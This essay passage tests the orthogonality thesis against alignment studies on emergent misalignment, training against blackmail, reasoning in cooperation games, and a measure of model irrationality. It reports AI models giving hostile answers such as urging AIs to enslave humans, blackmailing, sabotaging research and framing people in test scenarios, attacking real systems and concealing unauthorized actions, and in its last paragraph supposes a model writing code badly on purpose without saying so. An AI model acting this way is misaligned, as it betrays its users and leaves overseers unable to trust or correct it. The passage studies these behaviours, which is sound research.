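Some critics accept that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals but deny that the two vary independently. They think greater intelligence changes an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones. They call this relation oblique, meaning neither parallel nor orthogonal.

One of their reasons is that goals depend on how an agent understands the world, and learning can change that understanding. A man who wants above all to please the god of the river may learn enough about rainfall to stop believing in the god. He might then devote himself to the river, to his village's rituals, or to nothing at all. In each case, learning more would have changed what he pursues.

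Another reason is that beliefs and values are hard to tell apart. In expected utility theory, an agent's choices depend on its probabilities multiplied by its utilities, so a difference in one can cancel out a difference in the other. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance of rain, and minds getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Bob thinks the chance is 1 in 2, and minds getting wet only one and a half times as much. The expected cost of leaving the umbrella, compared with that of carrying it for nothing, is

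- for Ann, (1/3 × 3) to (2/3 × 1), or 3 to 2
- for Bob, (1/2 × 1.5) to (1/2 × 1), or 3 to 2

Two agents with different beliefs and values may both take an umbrella, and nobody could tell from this choice that they differ. If different combinations of belief and value can produce the same behaviour, and if intelligence improves beliefs, then it is doubtful that an agent has a separate set of values that intelligence does not affect.

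This second reason matters less for safety than it might seem. A machine that would turn the world into paperclips however skilled it became is equally dangerous whether people call its motive a goal or a very stubborn belief. The river god example is a bigger problem for the thesis, because some goals may not survive a better understanding of the world. But such goals seem to involve a mistake about what exists, and a paperclip maximizer that learned particle physics could still recognize paperclips. The critics also don't expect changes in goals to make agents kinder. They think an intelligent machine could abandon the goal its designers gave it and adopt another that people would dislike just as much.

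### Narrow training, broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that it was surprisingly easy to make a capable language model callous, which should be difficult if caring about ethics is tied to intelligence. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it a little further on a small set of examples. In about 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. None of the examples discussed ethics or people.

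The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. It gave misaligned answers to a selected set of these questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. These answers included dangerous advice and the suggestion that AIs should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the researchers kept the code equally flawed but had users ask for insecure code for a computer security class, so that the assistant was no longer betraying anyone.

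In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of the answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

These experiments are evidence against the stronger reading of Railton's hypothesis, since a small amount of training turned helpful models against their users but left them coherent. However, coherence is a fairly low standard, because a model could lose some of its mathematical ability and still write a fluent threat. Railton's hypothesis also concerns how capacities develop, so he could reply that the models had already learned from decent human writing before this training, and that abilities acquired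 that way can survive a later change in values.

If that reply is right, callous systems might be less likely, but they would still be possible. The orthogonality thesis requires only that a capable agent with bad goals can exist, even if that agent had to be decent first.

The experiments also support the conclusion that a model's values tend to change together. Betley and colleagues trained the model only to write code with undisclosed security flaws, and it also became hostile to people. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, offers a likely explanation. Fine-tuning had strengthened internal activity associated with morally dubious characters, and training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the change in behavior. The models seem to have learned which sort of character would write such code, and then behaved like that character in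 other ways.

On Bostrom's graph, a designer could pair a given level of intelligence with nearly any goal. In practice, a designer might find it hard to train a language model that sabotages code but is otherwise kind. This limits which values are likely to occur together, but it doesn't link values to ability. A model can acquire the whole character of a helpful assistant or of a villain, and neither the fluency of its answers nor its size seems to determine which.

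### Training with reasons

If values change together, good values might spread as widely as bad ones. Anthropic's attempt to train Claude models not to blackmail people tests this. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training, then measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

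| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Examples of an AI advising users about the users' own dilemmas | about 1% |

The first set of examples showed exactly the behaviour the researchers wanted, in scenarios much like the test, but helped surprisingly little. In the advice examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or escaping oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These examples worked better, although they resembled the test much less. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of them were as effective as about 85 million tokens of the temptation examples that included reasons.

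The quality of the reasons mattered a lot. Claude drafted the advice and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this revision, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

These results suggest that models generalise more widely from reasons than from examples of good behaviour. But the models learned moral reasons that Anthropic had chosen, not mathematics or logic, so the results give critics of the orthogonality thesis little evidence that reasoning and good values belong together. The experiments with insecure code give some reason to fear that models might generalise just as widely from contemptuous reasons.

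The reasons may work by making the AI's character clear. An AI that refuses to blackmail someone might be honest, timid, or afraid of getting caught. If it explains that the threat would betray a person's trust, honesty becomes the more natural interpretation. The same idea would explain why training on insecure code for a security class did no harm, since the model had no reason to associate the code with a treacherous character.

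Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. When this collection was large and well made, the rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Models with this training kept their advantage over models without it after further reinforcement learning. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still showed this gap. A model can apparently learn what Claude's values are without fully adopting them as its own.

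### How far does good training spread?

Test results can overstate how well a model will behave elsewhere, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its training included temptation scenarios like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

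A few thousand bad examples can change a model's answers to unrelated questions, while careful training in good behaviour may have little effect outside the situations it covers. These findings are compatible with each other, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's values form a single unit. Betley's model gave misaligned answers to only some questions, and most of its answers to the selected questions were still acceptable. Perhaps training changes how likely a model is to act like a given character, and the situation also affects whether it does.

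OpenAI had less success than Anthropic in using documents to shape a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on texts about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the training that teaches it to reason. The texts about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the texts, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. In more realistic tests, the kind of text made little difference.

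On those tests the good texts gave the model no clear advantage either, which suggests that the later training mostly overrode the effects of both the good and the bad texts. This doesn't show that learning to reason corrected the bad values, because other material in the later training may have had the same effect. To show that reasoning itself favours certain values, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with later training that contained only subjects like mathematics and logic.

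*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) addresses whether better values reduce a model's abilities more directly than these studies of documents and reasons do. In it, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each kind while largely preserving the models' general abilities. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

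So a developer can change much of a model's conduct while leaving its skills mostly intact. Because the agents were looking for methods that preserved ability, their success shows that such methods exist, which is enough for a claim about possibility. It doesn't show that most changes in behaviour would preserve ability. In practice, the result favours neither good nor bad values, because a developer who can remove deception with so little loss of ability could probably add it with little loss too.

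### Reasoning and cooperation

Most of these experiments change a model's values but not its reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) instead ask whether models that reason more also treat others better. They had models play economic games in which cooperating helps the group but leaves the individual worse off. In one game, each player had 100 points and could either keep them or put them into a pool, which the researchers doubled and shared equally among the players.

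In a group of four, a player who gives 100 points gets only 50 back, so each player does better by keeping the points, whatever the others do. But if everyone gives, each player ends up with 200. GPT-4o gave its points 96% of the time, while o1, an OpenAI model with extended reasoning, gave them only 20%. Across six games, the reasoning models cooperated less and were less willing to punish players who didn't cooperate. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

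GPT-4o and o1 differ in many ways besides reasoning, but those differences don't fully explain why o1 was less generous. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason step by step before choosing, it also became much less generous.

It is less clear that reasoning made the models more selfish. A model that learned to reason by solving problems with correct answers may treat the game as another such problem, and the textbook answer in game theory is to keep the points. Its understanding of the task could have changed while its values stayed the same. People who play the same game in a classroom sometimes also switch to keeping the points when they realize that the teacher is testing their mathematics.

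Either way, the result counts against the idea that more reasoning reliably brings better conduct. These models behaved more as people in Grossmann and colleagues' studies expected a rational person to behave than as they expected a reasonable person to. The models' low earnings in repeated games also suggest that they missed the gains that all players can make by establishing trust. A better reasoner might notice this and cooperate more. But if it cooperated only because trust benefited it, it would stop when the benefit ended, so even a strong tendency for intelligent systems to cooperate would not show that they cared about anyone.

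### Bad values or bad reasoning?

When a system behaves badly, it may be pursuing the wrong thing or pursuing the right thing incompetently. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, try to measure the incompetence separately. They define a quantity called rational value risk:

R = expected utility of the best strategy − expected utility of the model's actual strategy

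Utility is whatever the evaluator chooses to measure, on a scale from 0 to 1. In mathematics, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the best strategy scores 1 and R is the model's error rate. In conversation, nobody knows the best possible answer, so Qian and He use answers from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in.

They followed Tülu-3 8B, a small open model, through three stages of training. It first imitated good answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally practised on problems with checkable solutions. The table gives R after each stage:

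| | Imitation | Comparisons | Checkable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (UltraFeedback) | 0.675 | 0.219 | 0.215 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.724 | 0.361 | 0.342 |
| Competition mathematics (MathArena) | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.992 |

Qian and He conclude that alignment training reduces irrationality but doesn't remove it. But failing to solve an olympiad problem in the competition tests looks more like a lack of mathematical ability than irrationality. Larger models did better on these tests, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.431.

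In the second stage, developers use comparisons largely to teach a model what people want, but this training also halved the model's errors in mathematics. People who want help with mathematics want correct answers, so training a model to be helpful also partly trains its ability. Greater ability and a more helpful manner will therefore tend to go together in commercial models. This makes some combinations of ability and values more common than others, but only because of what customers want, and a developer with other aims could reward other behaviour.

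The definition of R places no restriction on values. An evaluator could count paperclips instead of correct answers, and the formula would measure how far a machine fell short of the most it could make. A model that scored perfectly by that standard could score terribly by a human one. As with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, this doesn't prove that such a model is possible, but it does mean that calling an agent "irrational" in Qian and He's sense criticizes how well it pursues a goal, not the goal itself.

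R by itself also can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that doesn't use it. If a model objected to a program's purpose and deliberately wrote it badly without saying so, it would seem less rational by Qian and He's measure, even though it could have written the program well.
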